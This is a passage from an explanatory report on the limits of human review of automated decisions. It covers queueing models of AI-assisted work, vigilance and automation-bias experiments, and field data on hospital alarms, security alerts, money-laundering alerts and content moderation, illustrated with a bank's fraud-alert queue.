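where m is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy. The term c² measures how unpredictable handling times are: it is their variance divided by the square of their mean. Setting c² to 1 and adding the handling time gives the simpler formula above. Cutting m shortens the wait, but if a few cases become very long, c² rises and can outweigh the saving, because everyone else has to wait behind them.

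In the worked example, a task takes an hour by hand and varies little (c² = 0.10). With AI, it takes half an hour to check, and 15% of the drafts come back as rework. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, AI shortens the wait because a nearly saturated team gains more from any reduction in its work. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait falls from about five hours to three.

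The harm in this example is small, however. Bartolucci and Vivo compare waits before handling begins. Once handling time is added, a task takes about 93 minutes with or without AI at the slower arrival rate, and AI doesn't lengthen the total by more than about a minute at any rate. With these figures, the rework uses up the time AI saves but adds little beyond that. If AI saved less time or rework took more, the total would be clearly longer.

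AI can also stabilize the queue of a team that receives more work than it can do by hand, but only if checking and expected rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand. With the same figures, a team that can do one task an hour by hand and receives 1.1 an hour would have to send about 61% of its tasks through the AI to make its queue stable. If it received 1.2 an hour, even sending all of them would not be enough.

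The model's second result concerns how carefully people check. An hour spent on one draft delays every case behind it, and this cost rises as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a reviewer who weighs it correctly should read a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the delay, κ is how quickly checking removes risk and K is the cost of a missed error. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the team gets busier, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without reading it, and does so by sound reasoning, with no lapse of attention. Drafts that still get a check get a shorter one.

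These results come from equations with chosen parameters, not workplace data. Bartolucci and Vivo list automated decision rules and rule-based triage, along with text-writing AI, among the technologies that could produce the same pattern. The model understates a bank's risk in one respect, because it assumes errors are accidental, whereas fraudsters who learn which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold.

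### When load compounds and staff do not

So far the number of cases has stayed the same from year to year. Naito asks what happens if it grows by a constant percentage while the organisation adds a constant number of reviewers. Write W₀ for today's load (V × L) and g for its yearly growth, so that the load after t years is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its original size, reaching C₀(1 + at). If s = C₀/W₀ is the initial slack, load catches up with capacity when

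(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t ln(1 + g) = ln s + ln(1 + at).

The left side rises in a straight line. The right side starts higher if s is greater than 1, but the logarithm flattens as t grows, so the line must eventually cross it, whatever the values of s and a.

The equation also gives the time gained by adding staff. With no further hiring (a = 0), the crossing comes at t = ln s/ln(1 + g). Doubling capacity adds ln 2 to the numerator, so at 30% growth it delays the crossing by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. A second doubling needs twice as many new reviewers and adds another 2.6 years. An organisation that starts with twice the capacity it needs and hires a tenth of its original staff each year reaches the crossing after 3.9 years instead of 2.6.

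Growth matters more because it is in the denominator. Without further hiring, halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% multiplies the remaining time by about 1.9, and stopping growth removes the problem. In 2026 arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month, a measure that targets growth directly.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions hold. Naito calls the capacity constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis", meaning that nobody has fitted it to the records of a real institution. The growth rates are also assumptions. One study that Naito cites found that researchers who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, but this was a one-time increase, so it is weak evidence of annual growth. In a simulation, organisations that relied only on more and better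 supervision ran out of capacity after a median of five years, but this figure follows from the simulation's assumed ranges and is not a forecast.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish what is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit work for review. This includes patent offices, courts and scientific journals, but not hospital staff who review AI-assisted diagnoses, because the hospital controls the caseload.

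A bank's fraud alerts fit this pattern only partly. More payments usually bring in more revenue, and if the bank spends it on analysts, its review capacity can compound too. The load then overtakes capacity only if it grows faster. The bank also sets its own alert threshold, so it can always bring the alerts back within capacity, but it then misses more fraud. However, the number of fraudsters isn't fixed, and software lets each of them make more attempts.

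### Better models and machine checkers

A bank that cannot hire enough reviewers will look to better software, but Naito argues that greater accuracy never eliminates errors and may encourage more submissions. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

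The reply is weaker for fraud alerts. If the bank's model flagged 0.05% of honest payments instead of 0.5% and still caught 80% of the fraud, the alerts would fall from 53,975 to about 9,000 and the work from 4,500 hours a day to 750. With payment volume growing 30% a year, the work would take almost seven years to return to its original level. Naito would count this as a one-off reduction, which is right for one new model. But if the bank cut its alerts per payment by 23% every year, the workload would stay constant despite the 30% growth. Better models therefore solve the problem only if they keep improving as fast as the volume rises. Fraudsters who adapt to each new model make this harder.

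A bank could have a second model screen the alerts before any person does, but that model may dismiss real frauds. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones. Reviewers then have about 8,800 alerts to check, or 733 hours of work, and they never see 200 of the frauds.

The saving depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both were trained on the same labels and features, the second will probably flag many of the same legitimate payments, and most of the false alerts will remain. Reid and colleagues warn of the same weakness when one language model judges another's output, because the two may share errors or the judge may accept the other's output too readily.

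Naito also objects that someone must verify the checker, and that a person who approves its results without doing so certifies work that nobody has reviewed. The checker would save no time if someone had to reread every dismissed alert, but the bank could reread a sample. Rereading 1,000 of the roughly 45,000 alerts dismissed each day would take 83 hours and find four or five of the 200 missed frauds. An estimate based on so few cases could easily be off by half. Ten days of samples would reduce the uncertainty to about 15%, provided that the fraud did not change in the meantime. The bank would then know roughly how often its checker fails, but nearly all of the customers whose cases it got wrong would still have had no human review.

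## Experiments on monitoring and on checking a machine's advice

The bank based its staffing figures on the assumption that an analyst who spends five minutes on a fraudulent payment will recognise it. That assumption is unsafe, and so is the assumption that a supervisor watching a dashboard will notice when the refusal rate doubles. Psychologists have studied people waiting for rare signals since the 1940s and people taking advice from computers since the 1990s, and they have found different difficulties in the two jobs.

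### Two hours at a clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, observers watched a hand step round a dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research as it applies to tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

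Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement* and report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the fall with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the observer's performance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

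The display also affects detection, which becomes slower and less accurate when irrelevant events go by quickly, and worse still when they come at irregular intervals, because observers can no longer rest between them. Events in a live feed of payments are both fast and irregular. Experiments with more things to watch have had mixed results. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed signals throughout.

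People also miss brief signals more often than lasting ones. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the experiments done by then that signals which do not vanish produce no vigilance decrement. The decrement is therefore mainly a problem for the person on the loop, who has to catch a change on a moving display, such as a radar blip that fades. It is less of a problem for someone reviewing fraud alerts, which stay in a queue. Engineers can reduce the decrement by keeping an alarm on the screen until somebody acknowledges it, but this does not help with faults that trigger no alarm.

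### What gets worse

An observer who reports fewer targets may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or merely less willing to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every event makes an impression on the observer, that targets make a stronger one on average, and that the observer reports any impression above some criterion, much as the bank's software compares a score with a threshold. If the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, then

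d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of targets that the observer reports, F is the share of other events that the observer wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The first quantity, d′, measures sensitivity, and c measures how strict the criterion is.

In this invented example, an observer starts by reporting 80% of targets and later reports only 60%.

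| | Targets reported | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if only the criterion has changed | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Later, if only sensitivity has changed | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 |

An employer who counts only the targets found cannot tell whether an observer has become too strict or has lost sensitivity. An observer who is too strict may need to be told the consequences of a miss, while one who has lost sensitivity may need a rest or a better display. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) criticizes researchers for also still relying heavily on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times.

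Researchers who measured false alarms have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. By the late 1970s most experiments pointed to a stricter criterion. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues then pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of these conditions, and across a much wider range of tasks than Parasuraman's rule allowed. The average effect was 0.71. They calculated it by dividing the loss of sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch by a measure of the statistical error in the comparison over time, so it isn't directly comparable with effect sizes based on the spread between people.

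Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact of easy tasks. Suppose an observer at first reports 95% of targets and 0.9% of non-targets, then becomes stricter but stays just as sensitive, so that the figures fall to 80% and 0.08%. In a session with 100 non-targets, the experimenter would expect about one false alarm at the start and almost none later, and could easily record none both times. The drop in hits would then look like a loss of sensitivity.

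To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and lures alone, they found that observers had become stricter over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers dispute the argument and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that the team ignored large parts of the literature.

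Another, simpler possibility is that people stop looking for a while, or daydream. During such a lapse they report nothing, so hits and false alarms both drop. The formulas then give a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, even if neither has changed. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than of lost sensitivity.

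*Sustaining Attention for a Prolonged Duration Affects Dynamic Organizations* (2020) groups theories of why attention declines during long tasks into underload, overload and motivational control. In underload theories, the task is too dull to hold attention. In overload theories, it uses up a limited mental resource. In motivational control theories, people ease off once the effort seems to outweigh the benefit. An employer who believed the underload theory would give a supervisor more to do, while one who believed the overload theory would give less. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decline as a central open problem. Klein and Feltmate think each theory is partly right and that several causes often operate together.

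### Trained readers at their own pace

Regulators have applied the laboratory results to real work. European rules limit how long airport staff may look at x-ray images without a break, and English guidance told cervical screeners to pause every 10 to 15 minutes. But in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and knew of only four that had looked for it in live work.

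They added a fifth, with mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The 360 readers worked at their own pace and chose when to take breaks. As they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not measurably change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they recalled fewer healthy women. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

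In half the trial, the two readers of each batch worked through it in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both. This suggests that the pattern wasn't caused by difficult cases coming early. The pattern also held when Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared sessions of similar length, so it doesn't seem to arise just because readers who take long sessions are quicker and less cautious.

The finding is compatible with Mackworth's, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and a tired reader can stop. This freedom to stop also limits what the study can show about people who have to carry on when tired. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, also in live screening, the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter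 as they went on, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because readers there started from a different threshold.

The pace of work seems to matter more than how long people work. At an international airport, x-ray screeners who could work for up to an hour detected simulated weapons and explosives as well as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes. But there were signs that detection declined over time when the bags came quickly. Fraud analysts who set their own pace are more like the mammogram readers, while those who must clear an alert every 80 seconds are more like the screeners when bags come quickly.

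### When targets are rare

People may miss things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if they can search for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers now call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures without a tool.

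The obvious remedy is to let people correct a hasty answer. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave ten of their twenty participants a key that reversed their answer to the previous picture. These are the shares of tools each group missed.

| Pictures with a tool | No correction allowed | With correction, before using the key | With correction, final answer |
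|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually noticed the rare tool but had already pressed the wrong key. They found no statistically significant effect of rarity once people could correct themselves. But with ten people and 20 targets each in the rarest condition, the test could easily have failed to detect a modest effect, and the share of targets missed did rise from 4% to 10%. The result still suggests that review software should let analysts who clear an alert by mistake reopen it at once, before the software acts on the answer.

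The share of fraud alerts that are genuine falls within the range of these experiments. In the bank's table of thresholds, it is 7.4% at the setting that flags 80% of fraud and 2.2% at the setting that flags 90%. If analysts missed frauds at the rates in Fleck and Mitroff's first column, 19% and 31%, they would find 3,240 of the 4,000 frauds flagged at the first setting and about 3,100 of the 4,500 flagged at the second. The bank would flag 500 more frauds at the second setting, but its analysts would find fewer, even if it had all the analysts it needed.

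Dismissing a picture in under three seconds is a poor model of a five-minute investigation, so the bank should not base its plans on those percentages. But a second model that removed most of the false alerts, as in the earlier example, would leave a list in which about 43% of alerts were genuine, which might improve the analysts' judgment as well as reduce their workload. Fewer than one in 200 of the dismissed alerts is a fraud, though, so staff who reread a sample of them would probably overlook some frauds, and the bank would underestimate how often its second model fails.

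Evidence from trained staff is mixed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

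The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. It may also have made them more willing to recall cases, since a false alarm would not frighten any patient. They wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. A fairer test would need a clinic in which half the patients had cancer, which radiologists would notice.

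Other medical experiments found no such effect. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory, though a later reanalysis found that their confidence ratings had shifted. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

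People may also miss a particular type of target more often when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If analysts do the same, they will be most likely to miss a new kind of fraud in its first weeks, when the bank's model also has few examples of it.

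Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts a series of seven experiments in which neither slowing people's responses nor having two people search together helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. But *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports success with the two methods in its title, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that planted test cases help, mainly with targets like the planted ones.

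### Following the machine, and following its silence

In the experiments described so far, the observer had to find the target alone. A fraud analyst, however, starts from a score the software has already given, and a supervisor may rely on software to detect problems. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always accurate.

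People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those who had it made omission errors, missing events that the gauges showed but the aid did not flag. They also made commission errors, following the aid's recommendations even when the gauges and their own training contradicted them. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence.

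A supervisor who sees refusals climbing and does nothing because no alarm has sounded makes an omission error. An analyst who blocks an honest customer because the score is high, even though the file contains a plausible explanation for the payment, makes a commission error. The two need different safeguards. Better evidence alongside each alert can help an analyst resist a wrong score, but it cannot help when the software raises no alert. To catch those cases, somebody has to review payments the software has passed.

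Skitka and colleagues' participants could reliably catch the aid's mistakes by checking the gauges, but most reviewers have no check that reliable. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked paid online participants to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial and whether borrowers would repay a loan. Participants saw a statistical risk score, presented in one of several ways. Some presentations improved the predictions, but participants could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions under any of them, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed well. If this holds for professionals, a bank cannot expect analysts to override a score only when it is wrong. However, the participants were not judges or loan officers, and they had only a short description of each case.

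In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 studies of this kind in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of the individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference was 0.07 to 0.39, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

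The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at seeing when the advice is wrong. The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed losses on tasks where people chose between set options, as a fraud analyst does, and an average gain on tasks where they created something, such as a text. That gain came from a small share of the results and could have been chance.

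The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have since become much stronger, so adding a person probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks. The bank may still have good reason to keep its analysts. In most of these experiments the person and the machine had much the same information, while an analyst can call the customer and get information the model could not have had. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight if a person's main use is to stop the few disastrous errors.

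Professionals do not necessarily stop an unfair system either. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Making the AI fair reduced the gender bias in their decisions but did not remove it, because participants had their own biases. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the interviews also revealed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

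A single session may understate the problem, because reliance can grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on different forms of AI assistance. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave them the answer than on systems that helped them think it through. This reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when the advice later turned wrong. The article is a policy commentary and gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

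An approval button for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, works much like the systems that gave a direct answer, because the agent proposes an action that is usually right and the person clicks to approve it. Spatola did not test approval buttons. In his study, advice from a human expert swayed participants more than advice from an algorithm, which counts against the idea that people defer to machines in particular.

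### When people catch the errors

Software makers often add an explanation to each recommendation, hoping it will help reviewers notice the bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average. A Stanford University analysis cited by Spatola may explain why. Explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation took less mental effort than doing the task unaided and people had a reason to scrutinise the output. When checking an explanation means redoing the task, people may simply accept the answer.

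For the €900 transfer, "this recipient's account opened yesterday and has received 14 payments since noon" would be a useful explanation, because the analyst can confirm both facts in seconds. A chart of how much each of several hundred features contributed to the score would be a poor explanation, because even if it were accurate, the analyst couldn't tell from it whether the payment is fraudulent.

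Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, or before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs in which people had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown a recommendation with an explanation. They still followed it sometimes, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. If a bank let its analysts choose their software, they would probably choose a design that was less effective at preventing these errors.

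Deciding first also takes more of reviewers' time. If it turned a three-minute check into a five-minute one, the same staff could handle 40% fewer alerts, so a manager might reasonably keep it for cases where a commission error would do serious harm. It also isn't a complete remedy. In one version of Green and Chen's experiment, participants made a prediction before seeing the score and still could not tell how far to trust it.

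Training can help if it includes failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience an aid's mistakes during training, while others were only told that mistakes were possible. Those who had seen the aid fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. For watching tasks, *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones. Fisk and Schneider found no decrement in tasks that people had practised over several hundred trials until they could do them automatically. This required a target that always looked the same, and fraudsters deliberately vary what they do.

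### From an afternoon to a year of work

Fleck and Mitroff's participants searched pictures for about 80 minutes, and Mackworth's observers watched the clock for two hours, but an analyst may work with the same software for years. Some people will learn where it tends to go wrong and become better at catching its mistakes, while others will lose the skill to judge a case without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Experiments this short cannot show which change is larger, and the answer may differ between a bank that tells analysts about their mistakes and one that counts only the cases they close.

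Experimenters also have to make errors far more common than they are in a good live system, or they would see too few to measure. Suppose a bank's software gives analysts wrong advice once in 1,000 cases. To see how one analyst handles 20 such errors, a researcher would have to observe 20,000 cases. At five minutes per case and six hours a day, this would take 278 working days. If the advice were wrong in one case out of ten instead, the experiment would take three days, but the analyst would soon learn to be suspicious. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were as rare as they are in practice.

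People in a laboratory also know that someone is studying them and that no real customer will suffer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' results in experiments do not reflect their results in the clinic. Klein and Feltmate accept that no single study design avoids both artificial and uncontrolled conditions, and they want researchers to use several designs.

In an experiment, researchers know which decisions were wrong because they planted the errors. Live studies need an independent way to find out. The English screening study used biopsies and cancer registry records from the three years after each screening. A bank has no such registry and would have to judge its analysts by the same incomplete fraud labels it uses to train its models.

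## Field measurements of alert queues and mass review

Hospital monitors can store the signals that set off an alarm, so a hospital can often check afterwards whether the alarm was right. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) used such recordings to count every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco medical centre during March 2013. The units had 77 beds, about 66 occupied on an average day, and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

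Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of dangerous heart rhythms. They compared seven electrical traces of each heartbeat with blood pressure and other signals, and found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

The figures varied widely by patient and type of alarm. One patient, whose heartbeat was faint in most of the traces, set off 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 97% for one type of slow rhythm to 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A nurse who had learned from experience to expect nine false alarms in ten would be badly wrong about ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest kind, because about two in three of those alarms were real.

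A true alarm can also be useless. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and 502 of them were true. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device promptly ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

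Many of the alarms resulted from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a pulse of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. These two conditions triggered about 30,700 alerts in six days, although a nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the rhythm message. Movement caused other false alarms, since brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Sometimes only one of the seven traces stayed clean, and it was often not among the two that the monitor displayed. A nurse who checked the screen would then have seen traces that appeared to confirm the alarm.

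*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues did not. Intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received the manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm counted as ineffective, so the ineffective responses may include both neglect and sensible decisions by nurses who already knew what was wrong.

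Counts from other hospitals are hard to compare with these. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, with 771 in one unit. It also cites a children's unit where staff classed 68% of 2,176 alarms as false and another 26% as caused by their own handling of patients or equipment. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, puts the share of false alarms at 85% to 99%, but this includes correct but clinically insignificant alarms. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit, nearly half of them from pumps, ventilators and other equipment. The San Francisco count covered only the monitors, so nurses there probably heard more than 187 alarms per patient per day.

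### Security alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computer networks and investigates alerts from detection software. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who do this work and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in Britain. The figure in the title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Senior managers helped to recruit the participants, so the sample is not random.

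The interviews are more useful for showing what analysts mean by "false". Many of the alerts they complained about were benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly detected what its rule described but the activity was legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alert. The centre could not switch the rule off without losing its warning of real attacks. Detecting the phrase more accurately would not have helped, because distinguishing a sale from an attack required information about what the customer sold.

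Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how common such alerts were at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022. The system raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, a router was automatically blocking the source of 45% of the alerts. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts in that period and failed attacks 27%. Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01% to successful attacks and could not explain the remaining 24%.

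Automatic blocking still left about 14,000 alerts a day. If all nine team members had read alerts for six hours every day of the year, they would have had 14 seconds for each. A team with that workload has to dismiss most alerts in groups or by rule. The calculation understates the load because the centre had other sources of alerts that Yang and colleagues could not see.

The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in those four years, and analysts could not have found four of them from the network alerts, even with unlimited time to read them. When an attacker used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of 24,921 alerts was relevant. Over two decades of incident reports, the team discovered 66% of attacks on the day they happened but took 53 days on average to investigate an attack. Discoveries clustered in working hours, so an attacker who broke in at night could have several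 extra hours before being discovered.

As in the hospital, a few sources produced much of the load, with 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounting for 55% of the alerts. The way detection rules are written also affects the load. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), analysts have significantly more unnecessary work when rules do not limit repeated alerts or do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, written in the hope of catching more, also add work.

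In a survey of 2,303 security staff cited by Yang and colleagues, 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed by alerts and 55% were not entirely confident that they could prioritise and respond to them. These answers are self-reports, so they cannot show how many attacks staff miss.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) six cases built from the centre's own alarms. They asked whether each case was a real security problem, and why. The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Greater expertise or confidence was not associated with better explanations.

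Six cases at one centre cannot establish a general rate, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim one. But the gap between the two percentages matters to anyone who judges reviewers only by their decisions. When nearly every alert in a queue is harmless, an analyst who dismisses them all will almost always be right but will miss any real attack.

### Money-laundering alerts

People in banking often say that 90% or 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. Such a figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement unless it comes with the bank, the period and the definition of a false alert. An investigator closes an alert after finding too little evidence to report the customer, but neither closing the alert nor reporting the customer to the authorities proves whether the customer laundered money. The bank may never learn where the money came from, whereas a hospital can check a stored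 recording of a heartbeat.

The definition of a false alert can make a large difference, as Abolfadl's study of simulated payments shows. Its model raised 6,458 alerts on a test set with 44 confirmed criminal payments. Judged against those cases, at least 99.3% of the alerts were false. But 0.19% of all the simulated payments were criminal, which would put about 580 in the test set if they were spread evenly over time. If the model had flagged all of them, 91% of its alerts would have been false, and investigators would have dismissed more than 500 real crimes as false alarms. A real bank cannot make the second calculation, so Abolfadl argues that people should read published figures on money-laundering detection more cautiously.

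### Content moderation

Online platforms make far more decisions than any bank's investigators, and the EU requires them to publish a record of those decisions. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must normally tell the user why. It must also send this statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database holds billions of statements. Each records whether the platform used software to find the content and whether the decision itself was fully, partly or not at all automated.

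If a platform makes a billion decisions a year, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 5,600 people, each working 1,500 hours a year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 56,000. A very large company could hire enough people to glance at every decision but hardly enough to investigate every one, so a claim that people review its decisions means little without the time spent per case.

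The database does not record how long a reviewer spent on each piece of content. A statement includes the date of the restriction and may include the date of the post, which together show roughly how long the content stayed up.

The platforms also choose the categories. One may file an abusive post under illegal speech, while another files a similar post under a breach of its own rules. "Partly automated" can describe a person who investigates a machine's suggestion or one who just clicks to accept it. A platform that removes 10,000 copies of an advertisement may file 10,000 statements for what was in effect one decision. Differences between platforms in the share of automated decisions may therefore reflect how they report as much as how they moderate. Because platforms file statements only when they act, the database has no record of harmful posts that they wrongly left up.

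Appeals add human review, since the law bars platforms from leaving them to software alone, but the share of decisions that a platform reverses on appeal is not its error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, which is an error rate of 5%. One in ten users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, as does one in a hundred of the others. Reviewers uphold 80% of the justified appeals and mistakenly uphold 5% of the unjustified ones.

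| | Posts removed | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
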